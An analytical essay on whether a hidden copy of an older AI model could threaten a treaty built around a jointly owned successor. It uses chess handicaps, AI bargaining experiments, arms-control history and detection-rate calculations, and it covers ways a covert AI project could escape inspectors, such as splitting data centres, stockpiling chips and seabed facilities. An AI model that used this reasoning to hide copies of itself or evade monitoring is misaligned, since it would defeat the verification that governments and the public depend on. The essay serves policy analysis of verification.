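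A strong human player's chances against a chess program improve quickly as the program gives up pieces. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best human players, played four games against the program Komodo, which had various small handicaps, such as a missing pawn. He drew three and lost one. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon, a much weaker player than Nakamura, won a six-game match 5–1 against Komodo, which started each game without a knight.

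Each side starts with 39 points of material by the usual values, in which a pawn counts 1, a knight 3 and a queen 9, so the missing knight is about 8% of one side's material. With that advantage, a player who could expect to score almost nothing in an even match won easily. Four or six games are too few to measure how much material makes up for a given gap in skill, but the difference between the 5–1 result and an expected score of almost zero is far too large to be luck.

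The weaker player in these matches had more material, whereas a hidden copy would be both less capable and short of chips, so the results do not imply that an 8% advantage in compute would rescue it. The comparison works better if the pieces stand for everything else a superpower owns, such as soldiers, spies, factories and territory. If the successor had to defend one power while the other kept most of its army and a say over what the successor could do, the successor might in effect be playing without a knight. The hidden copy would then be helping a side that already had other advantages.

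The size of the handicap also depends on how the stronger player plays. A normal chess program chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well, so it may treat a position with a missing knight as nearly lost and do little to confuse its opponent. The developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since trained versions specifically to play without a piece against people. These versions learned what weaker players get wrong, and they have beaten grandmasters in fast games at knight odds. A successor that could practise against the old model should be able to learn the copy's weaknesses in the same way, so Smerdon's result seems to overstate the copy's chances.

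In chess, though, both players can see exactly which pieces are on the board and which are missing. In a dispute between states, the handicap might become clear only after one side had lost something important. A chess program also doesn't have to wait for two owners to approve its next move, as a jointly owned model might.

### When unequal agents bargain

The owner of a hidden copy might prefer bargaining for a better deal to fighting, and in bargaining the weaker side does not have to win outright. In December 2025 Anthropic ran a small market, Project Deal, in which its Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. In the version whose deals the employees honoured, the agents agreed to 186 trades worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each.

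Anthropic also ran versions in which it randomly assigned each employee an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. When both models sold the same item in different runs, Opus got $3.64 more for it. The employees with the weaker agent did not seem to notice that they had done worse.

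The $3.64 difference is about 17% of the average price, which is substantial but far less one-sided than the shutout on Zero Energy. Haiku still sold things and found bargains. In 2025, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had models of different strength haggle over 100 real consumer products and found a similar tendency. Stronger models generally got better prices, and some agents made expensive errors, such as spending more than their buyers could afford.

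Weaker bargainers do tolerably well partly because either side can refuse a deal. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $30 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $60. However clever the buyer's agent is, it can't get the bicycle for $20 unless the seller's agent makes a mistake. Its skill can only affect how the two sides divide the $30 gap between those limits. If they divide it equally, the price is $45. If somebody else then offers the seller $50, an equal division between $50 and $60 gives a price of $55, so the seller gains $10 without bargaining any better.

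This suggests that a hidden copy's negotiating skill would matter less than whether it changed what its owner could do without a deal. The other power might offer more to keep the agreement if the copy could rebuild a rival programme or cause serious damage. Otherwise, the copy would be a less skilled adviser than the one both governments already had. The three models in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario divided outer space based on the war they could start, which is very different from negotiating the sale of a bicycle.

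Weaker agents may also gain from tactics that have little to do with general ability. In 2024 Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that a model could improve its results against GPT-4 by about 20% if it pretended to be desperate. That probably reflects GPT-4's excessive sympathy more than bargaining in general, and a government would be less likely to make concessions because its rival seemed desperate. But as with the ring of stones in Go, knowing one particular weakness helped more than being stronger overall.

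None of these agents could threaten anyone. The stakes were small, a failed deal left both sides where they had started, and no agent was hiding a forbidden weapon. The experiments are evidence about ordinary negotiation between unequal systems. They help predict how the two powers might settle details of the successor's work, but they have little bearing on blackmail.

### A test that nobody has run

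None of these contests included a stronger AI system that knew a weaker one might be hiding and could prepare for it. KataGo was stronger but did not prepare during the games. In Zero Energy, people prepared carefully, but no AI defender responded to the attack.

AISI could get closer with tools it already has. According to Thesis9, AISI plans a new version of Zero Energy that separates an attacker starting outside the network from one with a foothold inside. That would help distinguish a hidden copy that has to start from nothing from one that was running before the handover. AISI could then have GPT-6.2 Astra defend the network while GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it, first with no time to prepare and then with a day or a month. Researchers could also limit how many repairs the defender can install, since real organisations are slow to install them.

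Detecting rare successes would take many more than 12 runs. If the older model succeeded once in 100 attempts, a test of 12 would show no successes about 89% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one would require roughly 300 attempts. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000, which is cheap for a government, though running the defender would add to the cost.

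Even then, the two models would be only about four months apart, whereas the successor might eventually be many years ahead of the hidden copy. A laboratory also cannot easily include in its tests the decisions that a real contest would depend on, such as whether a power company agrees to shut down for repairs or whether one of the successor's owners vetoes a search of its own data centres.

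## Whether the value of a hidden copy shrinks with time

The models in those tests were only a few months apart, but a settlement between rival powers might have to last for decades. The owner of a hidden copy could use it on the first day, leave it in a safe for twenty years, or spend those years improving it.

Nitze's test for arms treaties offers a way to compare these choices. Verification is good enough if

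d + r < b

where d is the time to detection, r the time from then to a working response, and b the time until the cheating pays off. Otherwise the violation is militarily significant, provided the payoff is large enough.

For a secret missile force, the clock starts when the cheater begins to build it. That starting point works poorly for a copied file, because inspectors may never find the file and d could be infinite. But a file on a disk does nothing, so b is also infinite until the owner acts. It makes more sense to start the clock at the first step that others could notice, such as moving chips or switching the model on.

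The honest side can also pass the test by making b infinite. If the successor has repaired the flaw an attack depends on, the attack never benefits the attacker, no matter how late anyone notices it.

### What wears out

Hidden nuclear weapons get worse with age because their tritium decays and missiles that nobody dares to test become less reliable. Model weights don't degrade, but the chips that run them wear out. The table uses tritium's twelve-year half-life and assumes that half of the chips in constant use fail every five years.

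| Years in hiding | Tritium left in a warhead | Chips still working | Weights intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 57% | 25% | 100% |
| 20 | 32% | 6% | 100% |

On these numbers, a covert project ages faster than a warhead, though a file stored in a safe does not age. Chips should last longer if the owner leaves them switched off, but the owner can't use them during that time.

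The owner could replace failed chips if it could get new ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think it would be feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips and only three make the fast memory they need. A covert project may therefore have to rely on chips hidden before the agreement, which are much harder to find.

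The software around the model also changes. The owner can preserve part of it by storing a complete set of machines and programs with the weights, but has less control over software elsewhere. If the successor rewrites the software that runs banks and power stations, much of what the old model learned about breaking into them will be out of date. The old model could still read a manual and learn the new software if its owner could obtain that software for it to practise on. Outdated knowledge is therefore a bigger problem for an attack that has to start immediately than for one with a year of preparation.

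### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Two real programmes show how long a government can hide something large. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or keeping such weapons. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories that developed them. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tons of anthrax in about ten months of wartime production.

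Outsiders had a strong clue fairly early, in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe it. Firm evidence of the programme's scale came only in October 1989, seventeen and a half years after the signing, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992, but foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories.

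In Nitze's terms, d was more than seventeen years and r was at least two and a half. The treaty provided for no inspections, so it is not surprising that it failed to catch cheats.

The programme's value to the Soviet Union is harder to judge. The country never used the weapons in a war, and it could not use them to deter or threaten anyone without admitting that they existed. Their only known victims were Soviet citizens. But if they were meant for a world war that never came, their failure to achieve anything in peacetime is weak evidence of what they would have done in one. Hidden AI weights kept for an emergency would be equally hard to judge.

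### The chemical weapons that Syria kept

Syria is a harder case for anyone who trusts inspectors, because they were in the country. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The declared chemicals left Syria in 2014 for destruction abroad, and inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). (The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which employs the inspectors.)

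After about a year, the inspectors suspected that the declaration was incomplete, but this did not lead them to the weapons. They have raised 26 outstanding issues since 2014, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven.

The Syrian government fell in December 2024, and its successor invited the inspectors to look again. The inspectors had a list of 26 declared sites and more than 100 others that might have been involved. In May 2026, about twelve and a half years after Syria joined the treaty, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's delegation counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to Fenix Insight. The rockets were the type used at Ghouta, and the new government had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents by then, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

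Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that this was the first time since 2014 that they had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria, and that in early November they found what they believe is more equipment from the programme. The bombs were empty. But the search had also turned up another production facility and an ingredient for nerve agents, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026).

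The inspectors dug up hidden barrels that had deteriorated, and the chemical agent in them had partly broken down. Other items may never turn up. The Syrian army is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders vanished from a site near Aleppo. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) includes an interview with Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, who does not "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration".

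Unlike the Soviet Union, Syria used what it had kept. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. The chemicals Syria had declared were long gone by then, so it must have held some back or made more. The bombs found in 2026 match those used at Khan Shaykhun and in a March 2017 attack on Ltamenah, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

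The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after Khan Shaykhun. Three days is a very short r by the standards of arms control, but sarin kills within minutes, so b was shorter still. The response didn't stop the next attack either. A year later Syria used chlorine in Douma, and the rebels there agreed to leave within about a day, though they had already endured weeks of bombing. (Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, so Syria did not need a secret stockpile for that attack.)

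None of this threatened the United States, so by Nitze's standard the hidden weapons were probably insignificant to it. But they mattered a great deal to people in Khan Shaykhun, who had no gas masks. The weapons did not save the government that hid them, which collapsed in under two weeks.

Chemists in Germany discovered sarin in 1938, and armies have had masks and antidotes for decades. When Syria used sarin in 2017, the weapon was 79 years old and the countries that opposed its use were far stronger than Syria. It still worked because nobody had given the victims masks or antidotes.

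### What inspectors could find of a covert AI project

A covert AI project would be easier to find than empty bombs, because it would use a lot of electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. The 500,000 in the *AI 2040* story would therefore need about 650 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station.

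Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller ones look much like other buildings. They also report that Epoch AI, using only public sources, located the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips and traced 15.7 million of the chips to a company, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Intelligence agencies should do better, since they can intercept messages and recruit spies.

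An owner could try to stay under the satellite limit by splitting the project up. At 130 megawatts per 100,000 chips, it would need 65 sites of 10 megawatts each. If each site had a 1% chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one was exposed would be

1 − 0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 48%

and the discovery of one site might well lead to the rest. Splitting the project would make each part harder to see but give more people a chance to make a mistake.

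Stricter rules would force more splitting. Under a treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. A cheater with 500,000 would need 31,250 separate sites to keep each one within that limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a network of that kind would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of places, and no government could be sure that all of them would stay silent. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work.)

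The Soviet biological weapons program is a reason to doubt this. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet more than fifteen years passed before a senior member defected. Many knew only their own part of the work, and Soviet citizens could not easily leave the country. A treaty that protected and rewarded informants would make disclosure more likely, though a government that meant to cheat would try to keep its staff away from foreign inspectors.

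The chance of detection probably also changes over a project's life. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a data centre on the seabed with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The best ways to find one would be to watch the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. After construction it would be much harder to detect, although the hands-on repairs that large training runs need might still reveal it. If that is typical, an inspector's best chance comes early, and a project that goes undetected in its first years may last a long time.

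### The odds of staying hidden

Suppose that inspectors find covert projects at a constant rate of 20% a year. If that rate acts continuously, the share of projects still hidden after t years is

e^(−0.2t)

which comes to about 14% after ten years. (If 20% is instead the chance of getting caught in each calendar year, the share is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.) The result depends heavily on the rate.

| Detection rate | Still hidden after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
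|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 95% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 20% a year | 82% | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 50% a year | 61% | 8% | 0.7% | Almost none |

Nobody knows which row is right. The Soviet and Syrian programmes stayed hidden for a combined total of about 30 years before the two discoveries. That implies about a 7% chance of discovery each year, at which half of all projects would last a decade. But two cases are a small sample, and people remember these two because they lasted so long, so 7% looks too low for cheating in general. The estimate also leaves out programmes that nobody ever found, which would lower it. Both discoveries followed political upheaval that inspectors could not have planned.

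*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a detection probability of about 90% for significant diversions of nuclear material, a target from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A search that finds 20% a year needs eleven and a half years to reach 90%. The paper also applies the target to secret enrichment plants, which seems optimistic, since it is easier to notice material missing from a known store than to find an undeclared plant.

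A constant detection rate is also unrealistic because some projects are better hidden than others. Suppose half of them face a detection rate of 50% a year and half face a rate of 5%. After ten years, about 31% are still hidden, and 99% of those are well-hidden projects. Ten years without a detection would therefore show that few poorly hidden projects remained, but it would be much weaker evidence that no well-hidden ones existed.

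Finding a project is useful only if there is still time to respond. At a constant rate λ, the chance of finding it in time is

1 − e^(−λ(b − r))

as long as b is longer than r, and zero otherwise. With λ at 20%, a project that needs ten years to pay off, and a response that takes one, the chance is 83%. If the response takes five years, because the governments spend four of them arguing, it falls to 63%. If the project needs only three years and the response takes one, it is 33%.

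These rates describe projects that use chips. For a file in a safe, the rate may be close to zero.

### Four periods

How a hidden copy's value changes with time depends on which of the three kinds it is. The table divides the settlement into four periods, the last of which can take two forms, and shows when each kind would be militarily significant between the two powers.

| Period | Weights in a safe | Covert project | Copy already running |
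|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | Yes, if the owner can still use old chips | Yes, if it can attack at once | Yes, if the successor cannot act within hours |
| Early growth | No, if monitors watch all known chips closely | Yes, while vital systems lack repairs | Yes, while vital systems lack repairs |
| Maturity | No, if monitoring continues | No, unless a serious harm still has no defence | No, unless a serious harm still has no defence |
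| Freeze | No, if monitoring continues | Yes, if the cap comes early and the project stays hidden | Yes, while vital systems lack repairs |
| Collapse | Yes, if the rival has no reserve and usable chips exist | Yes, if the rival has no reserve | Yes, if the rival has no reserve |

### The handover

A copy that is already running needs the least time to carry out an attack (b). Suppose it has kept access to a rival's power grid and needs six hours to shut the grid down. The successor notices after one hour but may act only once both governments agree, which takes two days. Detection and response (d + r) then take 49 hours, far longer than b, so the copy is significant. If the successor could act on its own within five hours of noticing, the attack would fail. At this stage the treaty's rules may matter more than the capability gap, which is still small.

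A covert project with working chips could do the same damage, since it can start the hidden copy at any time. The copy's other use, rebuilding a rival programme, takes years and hardly matters yet.

The value of a stored file depends on whether its owner still has the old chips. In *AI 2027* the chips are replaced in stages, and until that is finished each country has data centres that can run its old model. A government that cheated could load the file onto them and have a large working system within days. Everyone would notice, but d is only one part of the sum, and the other side might have no effective response ready. Once the old chips are all gone, the owner has to find new ones, and b rises to months or more. This is probably the largest single fall in the file's value, and it doesn't depend on the successor becoming more capable.

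Attacking in the first week would be odd for a government, since it would lose the agreement before getting any of its benefits. The danger of an early attack is greater if the government signed only to get its rival to disarm.

### Early growth

Over the next few years the successor pulls ahead of the hidden copy, but many of the systems the successor could protect still run old software. For harms that need only a fixed level of ability, the number of unprotected systems matters more than the successor's lead. For example, if 1,000 water companies use equipment that the hidden copy can break into, the risk depends more on how many of them remain unprotected than on how far ahead the successor is.

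| Share of the remaining companies repaired each year | Still vulnerable after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 237 | 56 |
| 50% | 31 | 1 |

The danger shrinks only as people install the repairs. Doubling the share of repairs installed each year would reduce it far more than making the successor ten times smarter, unless a smarter successor could also persuade water companies to shut down for maintenance.

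An attack on 237 small water companies would be a disaster for the people who depend on them, but it might not change what either power could achieve by force. Losing a national grid or a military command network might change that. If the two governments repair the grids and command networks first, a running copy or a covert project could stop being militarily significant within a year or two, well before it stopped being dangerous. If they leave the hardest systems until last, it will remain militarily significant for much longer.

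Rebuilding becomes less of a worry in this period, because a covert project that takes five to fourteen years to match one year of open progress falls further behind every month.

A file in a safe is useful only if its owner can get chips, and a general search for cheats may not be fast enough to prevent that. Suppose it takes six months to divert enough chips and one month to respond. Inspectors then have five months to notice, and at a detection rate of 20% a year they have only an 8% chance of doing so. The file stays insignificant only if somebody watches known chips far more closely. Koopmanschap and Barten describe sealed cameras, power measurements and inspectors inside every declared data centre, which should reveal a large diversion within days. If the owner already has a warehouse of uncounted chips, it can start a covert project without diverting any, and the outlook is much worse.

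### Maturity

After ten or fifteen years of growth, the successor should have closed most of the routes that an old model could use to attack. For those attacks b is infinite, and late detection does no harm. A covert project that couldn't replace its chips would have lost three-quarters of them by the tenth year, and at a 20% detection rate only one in seven such projects would still be hidden. A copy that had kept running would have had to avoid a much stronger system for years. None of the three kinds of copy would normally matter against the other power by then.

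The argument that a hidden copy loses value with time assumes that the successor was free to grow, that people installed the repairs, and that somebody worked out a defence against the slowest harms, such as a designed disease. If one serious harm still has no defence, the copy remains just as able to cause it. A covert project that had found a much more efficient way to build AI would also be an exception, but only if it found the method before the successor did.

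A hidden copy may also threaten countries other than the two powers. A joint successor would presumably protect its owners first, and a third country might get the same repairs years later or not at all. The owner of an old model could then use it against a neighbour, much as Syria used sarin against towns that had no protection. Under Nitze's test, such an attack would be insignificant unless it shifted the balance between the two signatories, which seems a fault in the test. The attack might shift that balance if the neighbour was an ally of the other signatory and had important bases.

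### A freeze

The honest side's lead over a hidden copy grows as long as the joint successor keeps improving. If the two governments cap the successor instead, a covert project can start to catch up.

Suppose the hidden copy and the successor are equal at the handover, the successor grows for T years before the cap, and the covert project takes k years to make one year's worth of open progress. The project reaches the capped level after

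k × T

years from the handover. The table uses the two values of k mentioned above and gives, in brackets, the chance that a project stays hidden that long at a detection rate of 20%.

| Growth before the cap | If k is 5 | If k is 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years (37%) | 14 years (6%) |
| 2 years | 10 years (14%) | 28 years (0.4%) |
| 5 years | 25 years (0.7%) | 70 years (almost none) |

A cap on the successor reverses the trend, but the effect depends mostly on when the cap comes. If it comes after five years of growth, a covert project would need a generation to catch up, and its chips would fail long before then. If it comes after one year and k is 5, the project has a better than one in three chance of catching up undetected. A freeze on the day of the handover helps a cheater most, because the hidden copy equals the successor from the start and anything the project adds puts it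 ahead. Governments that are nervous about the successor might well choose to freeze it that early.

The calculations leave out failing chips, which would slow the project, and leaked methods or self-improving software, which would speed it up. A capped successor can also keep installing repairs, so the harm the old model could do would keep shrinking. But the hidden copy's owner would have years to study a defender that no longer changed, and studying a fixed opponent is what made the Go program KataGo beatable.

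Scher and colleagues describe in detail what a freeze might involve, though for a world without a joint successor. Their treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. At the speed given earlier for an H100, 16 H100s would need more than six years to reach that limit, so small groups of chips pose little threat. A hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, would reach it in four days. With b that short, inspectors have to catch the owner while it is still collecting chips.

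The treaty would also ban research into better AI methods, because it would reduce the number of chips a cheater needs. Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI would weaken it. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect that as violations require less compute, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of any such regime to fail. A freeze that began only after two national models had surpassed human experts would start from a much worse position.

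### A collapse

The successor might also stop running, either because it broke down or because the two governments quarrelled and switched it off. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a LessWrong post about the *AI 2040* plan, describes the breakdown of a deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than covert projects. The two risks are connected because a covert project, or a hidden copy that had been harmless for years, could suddenly become valuable if the deal failed.

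While the successor worked, the old weights mattered little, even though they were still intact after twenty years. With the successor gone, the old model may be the most capable system anyone can run. If the data centres can run it, b drops from months to days. An honest rival that destroyed its own model would have to train another, which might take years, so r would be far too long even if d were zero. If the rival could still reach a declared reserve, r would fall to days and the hidden copy would lose most of its advantage.

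Chips could also decide the outcome. The LessWrong post suggests that governments prepare in advance to limit one another's computing power if a deal breaks down, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". These preparations would make a race between the two powers less likely. But if each destroyed the other's data centres, the hidden chips would be more valuable, as they would be if the world had dismantled its chip supply. A project that began with 500,000 chips and lost half of them every five years would have about 31,000 left after twenty years, and those might be the only chips on either side that could still run an advanced model.
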